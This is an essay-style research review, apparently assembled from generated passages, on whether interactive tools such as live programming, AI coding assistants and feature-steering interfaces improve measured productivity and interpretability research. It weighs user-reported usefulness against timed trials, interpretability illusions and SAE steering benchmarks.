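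The researchers recruited people with experience of live programming because they suspected that earlier participants hadn't known how to take advantage of it. This choice is reasonable, since beginners may not show what a tool can do, but it makes the result harder to generalize. People who normally work with live tools may be out of practice without them, so the experiment could overstate what other programmers would gain by switching. Testing programmers both with and without live programming experience, after enough training for each group, would separate the benefit of the tool from the benefit of familiarity.

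Inspecting a program is also easier than inspecting a language model. A programmer who looks up a value called "total price" can usually trust the name, because another programmer chose it to describe what the value is for. A feature's label is only a guess, and seeing the feature's activity sooner doesn't make the guess more accurate.

### A scientific tool without a comparison group

None of these experiments covers a whole scientific project. Papers that present new research tools often do, but they rarely include a comparison group. A recent example is *MIA* (Rave, Kronenberg and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for chemists who study tissue and other materials. Their instruments produce images in which each pixel has hundreds of measurements. MIA arranges the pixels on a map so that chemically similar ones lie close together. When the user draws a loop around a cluster, the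 software immediately shows where those pixels are in the image.

In one example, the chemists studied a nine-million-pixel image of a chicken embryo section. They selected a cluster from the heart and used MIA to make a new map of only those pixels. The pixels split into two groups, which matched the heart's chamber and its muscle. Exploring a large dictionary of features is a similar task, since the researcher looks for groups and then tries to interpret them.

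Rave and colleagues support this split by showing that the two groups have different average measurements. This is weak evidence, because the software used those same measurements to separate the groups, and any such split tends to produce different averages. The match with the heart's anatomy is more convincing, because the map didn't use the pixels' positions. But a script could also have made a new map of each cluster, so the example doesn't show that the discovery required a live tool.

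Rave and colleagues argue that MIA is easier for chemists who don't program than a notebook that uses the same methods, faster with millions of pixels, and better at showing the effect of each change immediately. They accept that scripts are more flexible, and see the two approaches as complementary. Their arguments are plausible, but they "do not claim a controlled comparison".

Their other evidence is a questionnaire completed by six experts, all of whom had helped develop the software. The experts gave MIA an average usability score of 84.2 out of 100. They said it helped them notice patterns they hadn't set out to find, and several valued not having to move data between programs. That last benefit comes from having everything in one place, which a well-organized set of scripts could also provide.

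Rave and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They say that case studies are an established way to evaluate such tools, and that a controlled comparison would have been confounded because the respondents were also developers. That is a good reason not to test those six people, but other chemists could have taken part.

Case studies like these have an advantage over laboratory tasks because the questions are real. In another of MIA's examples, the chemists wanted to know whether gadolinium, a metal that patients receive before some MRI scans, remains in nerve tissue afterwards. Unlike a student who has 15 minutes to write down observations about an invented shop, people with a question like that have good reason to care whether the answer is right, and they know enough to recognize some false patterns that a student would accept.

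But a case study usually begins with a success. Rave and colleagues consider it significant that even experts who used to write their own Python scripts adopted MIA. We would learn more from knowing how many other chemists tried the software and went back to their scripts, and how many patterns that looked promising in MIA later turned out to be false.

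## Experiments comparing how useful a tool feels with how much it helps

The chemists who rated MIA highly may have been right that it helped them, but nobody timed them without it. In a few experiments, researchers have both asked people how much a tool helped and measured the effect. The best known, on AI coding tools, tests whether people can tell if a tool is saving them time. It doesn't test interactivity, since programmers work interactively with or without AI.

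### A trial of AI coding tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the trial at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They described each task in advance and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, and the Claude models of early 2025.

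The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took the programmers 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI.

The measured times came from the programmers' own reports of how long they had spent on each task, so their overall impression conflicted with what they had reported task by task. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without it, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they misjudged how much difference AI would make.

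Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts for forecasts, and both groups expected AI to cut the time the tasks took by nearly 40 percent. These experts hadn't done the tasks, so using the tool can't explain their error. The programmers' belief may also have been mostly a prior expectation that they hardly revised.

The belief probably slowed the programmers down. They could leave the AI off whenever they thought it wouldn't help, and Becker and colleagues list excessive optimism among five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown. A researcher who wrongly believes a steering page is her fastest option will also keep opening it when a script would be quicker.

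### Later trials and surveys

The slowdown is an outdated estimate of the effect of AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025. It reports that many more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and that 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Lower pay also put off some programmers, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

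| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks AI probably did speed programmers up by early 2026, but considers these data only very weak evidence of how much. More recent evidence also points to a gain. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI. METR also estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance, as summarized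 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

Tools that help can still feel more helpful than they are. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI had made their tasks and how much more valuable it had made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR suggests that people take on extra tasks because AI makes those tasks quick. In its example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data that would have taken much longer without AI but isn't that important for the project.

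Neither figure comes from measured output. METR examined seven people who gave at least two answers of 10 times or more when asked about value, and could inspect the public work of two. It concluded that both had overstated their gains. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, similarly found that results were most positive when researchers asked about perceived productivity or described general tendencies. Objective measurements included substantially more neutral and negative results.

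### Less effort in the same time

People may judge a tool by how hard the work feels. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 836 people small tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medalists or editing a text. Some worked alone, and others could use a chatbot. Another 401 people only predicted how long the tasks would take.

Task times with and without AI did not differ significantly overall, although AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. The predictors had expected it to save an average of 68.5 seconds per task. Their predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but tasks done with AI took almost a minute longer than they predicted. People using AI still reported 0.61 points less effort on a seven-point scale.

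Effort ratings were only weakly related to completion times, with a correlation of 0.26. They account for about 7 percent of the variation in times (0.26 squared), so they are a poor guide to how long a task takes.

Trying the tool doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports a similar gap, with predicted times of 43.3 seconds and actual times of 86.2 seconds. After a task, people who had used AI agreed more strongly than those who had worked alone that AI was faster.

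Usability researchers Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk warned in 2000 against treating satisfaction, speed and quality of results as substitutes for one another, and a 2007 meta-analysis by Hornbæk and Law found that correlations between them were generally low. A high usability score is therefore a reason to expect people to adopt a tool, but weak evidence that it will improve their work.

### Interactive and static explanations

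Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran the closest test of interactivity itself in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They showed people an AI system's predictions and varied how participants could explore the reasons for those predictions. In three separate tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and which of five professions a person had, based on a short biography.

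Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 online workers for each task and divided them among six conditions. With static help, participants saw the AI's prediction and colors marking the attributes or words that had influenced it. With interactive help, they could also change the input and see how the prediction changed. They could adjust a defendant's age with a slider, choose a different offense, or delete words from a biography. They also saw a table of the weight the AI gave to each attribute.

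Interactive help didn't make people significantly more accurate than static help in any of the tasks. The study was large enough to make a big benefit unlikely. Each condition had 216 people, who each judged ten cases like those in the AI's training data and ten unlike them. If about 60 percent of answers were correct and the answers were independent, the margin of error for the difference between two conditions on one kind of case would be

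1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 2,160) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percentage points.

Participants' ratings of how useful the AI's help was didn't match where it improved their accuracy. In both defendant tasks, they found the help more useful when it was interactive, although neither interactive nor static help made them significantly more accurate than having no AI. In the biography task, seeing the AI's predictions did improve accuracy, but participants didn't rate the interactive version as significantly more useful than the static one.

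Interactive work also took longer, 12 minutes compared with 7. With equal accuracy, people gave about 40 percent fewer correct answers per minute (1 − 7/12 ≈ 0.42). This figure overstates the slowdown somewhat, because the faster group included people who had no AI help and fewer training examples. Liu and colleagues also set no time limit, because they wanted people to explore.

Exploration may even have drawn attention to the wrong attributes. In the pretrial release task, people who had used the interactive version were more likely to name age and type of offense as important to their decisions, and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three attributes most closely related to the outcome. In the reoffending task, users of the interactive version more often named race and sex. Liu and colleagues suspect that interaction can reinforce existing biases, although this part of the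 study was exploratory.

In a 15-person pilot by Liu and colleagues, participants either left the interactive controls alone or played with them too much. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." In response, the researchers added a video with an example, but a short video can't replace weeks of practice.

There is reason to expect interactivity to help more in interpretability than it did in this study, partly because the study's AI was a linear model, which multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Changing the offense moves the score by the same amount for every defendant, so a user who has seen the weights has little left to discover by experimenting. Steering a language model can have different effects at different strengths and on different prompts, as the "AI self-disclaimer" feature showed.

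Participants also had to make decisions about defendants, whereas an interpretability researcher wants to understand the model. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Cheng and others in which interactive explanations did improve people's understanding of a model. A tool could help someone understand a model without improving the decisions they make with it, particularly if the model is often wrong.

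### Redirecting an image classifier's attention

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested 18 people with more relevant expertise, mostly graduate students in machine learning. Each saw a photo of a bird, the species an AI had predicted, and five similar photos with the matching parts marked. They had to decide whether the prediction was right, which it was for half the photos.

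In the interactive version, participants could also select parts of the photo for the AI to focus on, then see its new prediction and explanation. They did this about twice per photo. Selecting parts of the photo resembles steering, since the user intervenes in how the model reaches its answer.

Participants made 1,400 decisions in 70 batches of 20. Accuracy was 73.57 percent with the interactive version and 72.68 percent with the static one. The difference was not statistically significant, but a useful gain is still possible. If the batches are treated as independent, the reported spread in accuracy gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 5 points worse to 6 points better with the interactive version.

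Nguyen and colleagues also looked at what happened after people redirected the AI's attention.

| AI's original prediction | Prediction after redirecting attention | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | 90.8% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong species | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong species | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right species | 65.4% |

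Participants seem to have trusted a prediction more when they tried to change it and failed. That helped when the AI was right, but when it was wrong and its answer didn't change, they did little better than chance. The same could happen with a mislabeled feature, because each prompt that seems to fit the wrong label will make that label look more secure.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that redirecting attention could do little to help in this task because the birds were already clear and central in the photos. They also point out that the underlying AI often couldn't find the right answer no matter where people told it to look. Their result bears on the common expectation that interactivity helps. It can't show whether these 18 people shared that expectation, because the study compared accuracy and not how useful the two versions felt.

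### Possible causes of the gap

Lower effort is the possible cause with the most evidence. Yu and colleagues measured effort and found that it fell when time did not. People who pasted the instructions straight into the chatbot also reported slightly less effort without finishing significantly sooner. But Yu and colleagues did not test whether lower effort makes people underestimate time. The people making predictions in their study hadn't done the tasks, so they can't have been misled by how easy the work felt. Some programmers in METR's first trial also said that AI made their work less effortful, but Becker and colleagues judged it unclear whether the programmers had traded speed for ease.

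Constant activity is another possible explanation, because a user who always has something to click or read may not notice time passing. The evidence for this is indirect. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found that scientists who accepted more lines of AI-written code at once tended to feel more productive. The survey didn't measure their output, so they may have been right. METR's screen recordings give the idea little support. Programmers who could use AI spent less of their time writing code and somewhat more of it idle, and they still believed they were faster.

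A sense of control could also make a tool feel useful. Liu and colleagues' experiment allows a partial check, because some participants trained with the interactive version and then made their decisions with static help. In the reoffending task, these participants found the static help more useful than did those who had trained with the static version. Both groups had the same help while deciding, so control at that moment can't explain the difference. The interactive training may have made the AI seem more understandable. The difference was not significant in the other defendant task, and the researchers didn't ask participants how much control they felt.

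A simpler explanation is that people rarely see how long the same task would have taken without the tool. The programmers in METR's study had to imagine the comparison, and their estimate afterwards was close to their forecast. Learning about such errors may help people avoid them. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in its 2026 survey. METR leans weakly towards the view that knowing its earlier findings had made them more realistic, but it also considers that they may have overcorrected.

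None of these studies varied effort, activity or control separately and then compared people's estimates with their measured performance. The explanations for the gap are therefore still guesses, and more than one may be right.

### Enjoyment over a long project

A tool that slows each task may still help a researcher if it makes her willing to keep working. Most of these experiments lasted minutes, whereas a research project can take months. Suppose a researcher makes one true finding an hour with scripts but gives up after 20 hours. If a steering page makes each finding take 19 percent longer, but she enjoys it enough to use it for 30 hours, she would make about 25 findings instead of 20. The page is worthwhile only if she wouldn't have spent the extra ten hours on something better.

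METR's second trial provides some evidence that people avoid work when they dislike the tools. One programmer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. But these people expected AI to save them time as well as effort, so their reluctance can't be attributed to enjoyment alone. Some also changed their choice of tasks to suit the AI. A researcher who enjoys steering might similarly keep studying features that respond well to a slider and neglect questions that need a long batch run.

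The Air Force cadets preferred time-sharing, but their course didn't test whether they would choose to keep programming for longer. Liu and Heer's participants didn't stop sooner when the charts were slower, but half-hour sessions are too short for most people to get tired of a tool.

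## What researchers have found by browsing and steering model features

Interpretability researchers credit interactive tools with several discoveries about particular models. Their accounts, like the case studies of MIA, mostly cover successful searches. Some habits these tools encourage, such as naming a feature after the texts that activate it most, have also misled people.

### Interfaces from activation atlases to attribution graphs

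Distill, an online journal, published articles with interactive figures, including Carter and Nielsen's essay on the font tool. Another Distill article, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), introduced the activation atlas, a map of what one layer of an image classifier responds to. The researchers ran a million photos through the classifier InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one random spot in each. An algorithm placed similar activations close together on a flat map. The researchers then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a picture for each cell that would produce roughly that average. In one part of the map, the pictures change from fur to paws to sand to water.

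A reader can explore an atlas interactively by zooming in, switching layers, showing only the activations that support one class, or comparing two classes. But the atlas comes from a batch analysis that runs beforehand and takes between several minutes and several hours.

Later interfaces deal with language models. Anthropic's reports on sparse autoencoders came with interactive pages for exploring features, and Neuronpedia offers similar pages for many open models. Circuit-tracer, an open-source library, computes attribution graphs, removes their less important parts, and lets users change features to see the effect. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents another interface, built on circuit-tracer, where users can also group features and change a whole group at once. These changes run as background jobs.

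| Interface | What the user can change | How soon the result comes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation atlas | layer, class or pair of classes, zoom | pictures are ready-made; a new atlas takes minutes to hours |
| Anthropic's attribution graphs | prompt, features to suppress or add | computing time not reported; a few hours to understand one short prompt |
| Neuronpedia | feature or graph to inspect, grouping of features | not reported |
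| Circuit-tracer and CLT-Forge | prompt, amount of pruning, features to change | not reported; CLT-Forge uses background jobs |

The hours in the second row come from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes the human effort needed for prompts of only tens of words. If understanding one graph takes three hours, computing it a minute faster saves about half a percent of that time, while a clearer display could save far more.

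### The baseball that turned a whale into a shark

Carter and colleagues used an atlas to compare the classifier's grey whale and great white shark classes. One picture on the shark side looked like white teeth and a pink mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball. According to MacSurfer's *Shark or Baseball?*, a copy of a 2019 WIRED article, the researchers noticed this while browsing. The atlas also showed that the activations behind that picture supported "baseball" more strongly than any other class.

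Researchers pasted a small picture of a baseball onto a photo of a grey whale, and the classifier's top answer changed to great white shark. With a larger baseball, the top answer became baseball. They also found evidence that the classifier recognized scuba divers' air tanks partly with its detectors for steam locomotives.

The researchers then ran a batch analysis, trying ten patches on 1,000 photos for each comparison. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about two out of five photos, or half if the researchers chose the best corner and size for each photo. They also tried patches of random noise to check that the baseball wasn't just covering up part of the whale.

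By browsing, the researchers chose the classes and got the idea that one detector was responding to two different things. A script could have helped with the second of these, because the atlas software had already calculated which classes each group of activations supported. The script could have listed every case in which activations typical of one animal also strongly supported an unrelated object, but somebody would have had to think of asking for that list. With 1,000 classes there are 499,500 possible pairs, and the article doesn't report how many the researchers looked at before they found the baseball.

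Three years later, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automated the search. For each pair of classes, the program generated ten artificial patches that fooled the classifier. It then searched 265,457 ordinary images for those that produced the most similar activations, tested the best 300 on real photos, and kept ten. People then only had to describe what the successful patches had in common.

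Casper and colleagues knew of nine earlier attacks of this kind on ImageNet, the photo collection used to train the classifier, and the program found working patches for all nine. Three of the nine came from work with feature visualization, the technique that produces an atlas's pictures. A wider search covered 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes and produced 50,000 patches, of which 6.9 percent fooled the classifier at least half the time. The program did much worse on unrelated classes. When it tried to make clothing look like traffic objects, only one patch in 1,000 worked that often.

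Batch analysis was clearly better at finding many such flaws, but Casper and colleagues already knew that pasted objects could cause them. Carter and colleagues had expected a different method to be better for a systematic search, but said the atlas had revealed that such patches existed before they knew to look for them.

### Planned rhymes and a default refusal

Another discovery came when Anthropic researchers set out to learn how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. They expected it to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line, in which case the attribution graph should have shown two parallel paths, one for meaning and one for rhyme. Instead, in a poem whose first line ended with "grab it", they found that features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before the second line began.

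The team tested this by changing the activations. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. These results are good evidence that the features influenced the whole line, at least in this poem.

Because the question was fixed in advance, a script could have answered it by taking 500 first lines, checking whether the activations at the line break predicted the eventual rhyme, and then suppressing the predicted word. The graph had the advantage of showing the influential features whether or not anyone had expected them. But a printed list of the most active features at each line break would probably have shown "rabbit" too, so this advantage doesn't depend on a tool that responds live.

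VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's Joshua Batson as saying that, before this research, he would have guessed that the model thinks ahead in various contexts. He considered the poem the most compelling evidence of this so far.

In studying made-up answers, the same project found that the model declines to answer by default, a result Anthropic calls counterintuitive. Some features produce this refusal, and others, active for familiar names, switch it off. The model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to answer about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. A batch comparison of real and invented names would have been a natural way to find features that distinguish them, but discovering that refusal is the default also requires tracing how those features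 affect one another.

In its article, Anthropic doesn't say whether the team made these changes live or with scripts, or how many graphs they studied without learning anything. It does say that researchers can use other methods on the same problems, and often have.

### Patterns on a map of features

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, report several observations from their own feature browser. The browser covers 65,000 features in each of 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The user chooses a layer and a list of concepts, and sets how closely a feature's label must match a concept. When Yan and colleagues searched for "fox", the browser consistently found features related to Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbor.

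A script could have done every step of this at least as well, except for choosing to look up "fox", which needed a person. The browser finds features by comparing the user's word with automatically written labels, and finds neighbors by measuring the similarity between features. A program could do both for every concept on the list and report how often the nearest neighbor has an unrelated meaning.

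The browser's visual displays can also mislead. One view reduces thousands of dimensions to two, and Yan and colleagues found that it distorted the distance between two features that were actually nearest neighbors. For one list of concepts, this view showed two large clusters in the middle layers, while a second view that links overlapping neighborhoods showed several smaller ones. A researcher who saw only the first view might have based a theory on the two clusters.

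### What successful cases leave out

The baseball and rhyme examples show that a person can get from a picture or a graph to a finding that survives a test, but not that this was the fastest way. Suppose one team finds a flaw after five hours of browsing, and another finds a similar flaw after 200 hours and forty false leads. Both could publish the same account, and a reader couldn't tell which team had the more productive tool.

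Carter and colleagues are unusually open about how selective their evidence is. They say they cherry-picked some examples, tested only one model, and found that not every comparison of classes reveals a working patch. But they don't count the comparisons that failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate. A log of every page they opened and every idea they dropped would have made that possible.

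### The interpretability illusion

Chris Olah, who worked on the atlas, told WIRED that people in interpretability often worry that "maybe you're fooling yourself". Two years later, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how easily this can happen. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google.

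The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 had a clear pattern in each collection of text, but the pattern differed between collections. In questions from Quora, the sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had looked at only one collection could have confidently given the neuron a name that didn't fit the others.

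Bolukbasi and colleagues then ran a more systematic test with 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Annotators read sets of ten sentences and looked for a shared pattern. Some sets contained a neuron's top ten sentences, some contained the top ten for a random direction in the activations, and others contained random sentences. The annotators didn't know whether they were reading top sentences or random ones.

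| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The most troubling result, in the first two rows, is that people found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons. A clear pattern was therefore no evidence that the neuron itself was special. They found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

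The paper gives three causes. First, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activations, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different place in each dataset. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top ten sentences often come from one small cluster and resemble each other, even if the direction has nothing to do with what they share. Third, some annotators saw patterns more readily than others. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another 40 in 25.

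Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For each neuron, the researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as activation increased. In any single dataset, this was true of 23 to 30 percent of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.6 percent of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the relationships found in one dataset did not hold in all four.

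A feature page could reduce this risk by showing top texts from several datasets side by side, along with texts that activate the feature only moderately. It could also occasionally show a random direction without saying so, to test whether researchers are too quick to name a direction confidently.

### When a feature's top texts don't predict its effect

Sparse autoencoders were meant to provide units with clearer meanings than neurons, and some evidence suggests that they do. But *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) identified another problem with labels based on the texts that most activate a feature. Such a label may correctly describe what activates the feature but not how the feature affects the output.

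Researchers gave each feature two scores based on the logit lens, a calculation that lists the words a feature would promote. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating words that are on this list. The output score measures how much more likely the model is to produce a word from the list when the feature is strengthened. In a sample of 100 features per layer from two Gemma models, few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones.

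One early feature responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering it had no clear effect at moderate strength, but at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A later feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at the right strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair, although hair was not what activated the feature most.

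A researcher who labels features from their top texts and then tries the slider might reject a correct label for the first feature because steering does nothing, and might never try the second as a way to make the model write about hair. Calculating the output score takes one run of the model per feature, so a script could screen the features before she opens the page.

### How often labeled features steer as expected

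In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on a much larger scale. They used Neuronpedia's labels to get 500 concepts for each of four sites, two layers in each of two Gemma models. For each concept, they steered the model at 14 strengths while it answered ten ordinary instructions. They used half the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to measure the result.

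A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so an answer that mentions ships repeatedly still scores zero if it doesn't address the question.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected a concept in a text. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

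| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap way of retraining the model | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

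The fourth method computes a vector from texts with and without the concept, the same way the font tool computed its bolding vector. This simple baseline beat the SAE features at both tasks.

The steering scores also limit how often a single live steer of a labeled feature could have worked. An answer that included the concept, followed the instruction and was readable scored at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5 percent of answers did all three, even at a steering strength chosen for each concept.

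Prompting can't replace steering when researchers want to learn what a feature does, because a successful prompt provides no information about the feature. The last two rows matter more for interpretability. Choosing a feature that better detected the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues say the poor results are partly due to Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas.

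### Better features and better labels

Several replies to AxBench found that SAE features steer better when researchers choose them more carefully. On the larger Gemma model, Arad and colleagues kept only features with a high output score, which raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Their scores without the filter were well above the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported, so some of the improvement over those earlier scores has another cause. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features failed the filter, and filtering does not help people steer those concepts.

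The filter may not work equally well everywhere. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested it on the smaller Gemma model, along with a new method that uses descriptions of both what activates a feature and what the feature does. Averaged over stricter and looser versions of each filter, the new method scored 23.2 percent higher than no filter and 30.5 percent higher than the output-score filter. By these figures, the output-score filter scored about 6 percent lower than no filter (1.232/1.305 ≈ 0.94).

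Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with tags people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They looked for features whose activity best predicted a tag such as "baseball" and kept the best 50 matches for each site. For each match, they tried 20 steering strengths, with 20 answers at each. On several sites, the selected features performed about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting. A hundred random features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as AxBench had reported.

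Their labels came only from what activated the features, yet they predicted the effects of steering well, even when the researchers stopped using the output score to select features. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' finding that few features are good for both capturing patterns in the input and steering the output. But even if such features are rare, a large search could find 50 of them, while a person opening random feature pages would seldom find one.

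Jørgensen and Hansen also combined manual tuning with a batch test. They inspected results and adjusted the settings over a few rounds, using one layer and seven of the sites, then applied the settings to another layer and to sites they had set aside. When they read the outputs, they found several that matched the label even though the AI judge had given them zero for the concept, an error they would have missed if they had looked only at the average scores.

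*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the strongest statistical link to a behavior often did not give the best set for producing it.

### Steerable features in an image model

Many features may have no clear effect at any strength. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with words. They set one feature at a time to a very high value and measured how the probabilities of about 5,000 words changed across many images. If a feature shifts all the probability evenly onto *n* words, its steerability score is

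n × (1/n)² = 1/n

They counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which in this simple case means fewer than ten words.

In CLIP's deeper layers, typically 10 to 15 percent of features counted as steerable. The most detailed count, from one layer, found 1,322 steerable features among 12,000, or 11 percent. About 100 of these were "perfectly" steerable, meaning they moved all the probability to one word. At a rate of 11 percent, someone who tried six random features would have about an even chance of finding none that were steerable (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50).

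A feature can score high without having a single meaning. Joseph and colleagues point out that a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promotes two kinds of dog. A feature with a low score may do nothing, but it may also work only together with others, or represent something the word list has no name for. A researcher who moves a slider and sees no change can't tell these possibilities apart.

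Steering can still be useful when researchers select the features for a task. Joseph and colleagues suppressed the features in CLIP that responded to text, which made the model harder to fool with misleading words written on a photo. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that SAE steering improved a larger CLIP model's accuracy on three datasets, but by less than it had improved a smaller model's. Both results came from tests on whole datasets.

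### Sweeping strength and depth

*CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of steering as a curve across many strengths, rather than at a single strength. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which a user says something like "I'm worried I might fail my exam", followed by a reassuring reply marked A and an unsupportive one marked B. One prompt in each pair ends with the answer A and the other with B. The average difference between their activations gives a direction for reassurance. The researchers added this direction to GPT-2 Small, an old model with 12 layers, at each strength and measured at later layers how strongly the model favored A over B.

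There are 66 ways to add a direction at one layer and read the effect at a later one (12 × 11 / 2), so testing them all with a slider would be very tedious. The curves showed differences that the researchers would have missed by testing only one setting. When they added the direction at the first layer, the effect was strong one layer later but weak by the end of the model. Adding it at the second layer gave a smoother curve. Random directions, and directions at right angles to the reassurance direction, had little effect in a test at one middle layer.

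The researchers also describe a tipping point, the steering strength at which the model switches from preferring one reply to preferring the other. In their example, it was close to zero. A model that is almost evenly split before steering will switch under weak steering, so the tipping point depends as much on the prompt as on the direction.

Ismail and colleagues note that they measured only the next word, and that the effect could fade or grow over a longer text. Another weakness is that the reassuring reply is always marked A. The direction may therefore represent the letter A as much as reassurance, and the measurement would look the same. Swapping the letters in half of the pairs would rule this out, but testing random directions or running a finer sweep can't.

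## User studies of interactive interpretability tools

The people who found the baseball patch and the planned rhymes used tools that they or their colleagues had built. In a user study, developers give a tool to other people, set them a task and record both failures and successes.

The best-designed user studies of interpretability tools tested newcomers, so they are the least relevant to research. Several teams randomly assigned newcomers to different ways of learning about AI, and the largest of these studies had 605 participants. The studies of researchers, engineers and computer science students had five to twelve participants each, and none compared separate groups.

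### Interactive and static lessons about AI

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study, *Thinking Like a Scientist*, and registered their plan in advance. They randomly assigned 605 American adults to an interactive web tutorial, a PDF with the same explanations but no simulations, or no tutorial. Each person was tested on one of four topics. According to *PatchLens*, users of the tutorial on language models hide a word in a sentence, see which words a model predicts for the gap, and watch the predictions change as they edit the rest of the sentence. Researchers work in much the same way when they try out prompts on a feature page.

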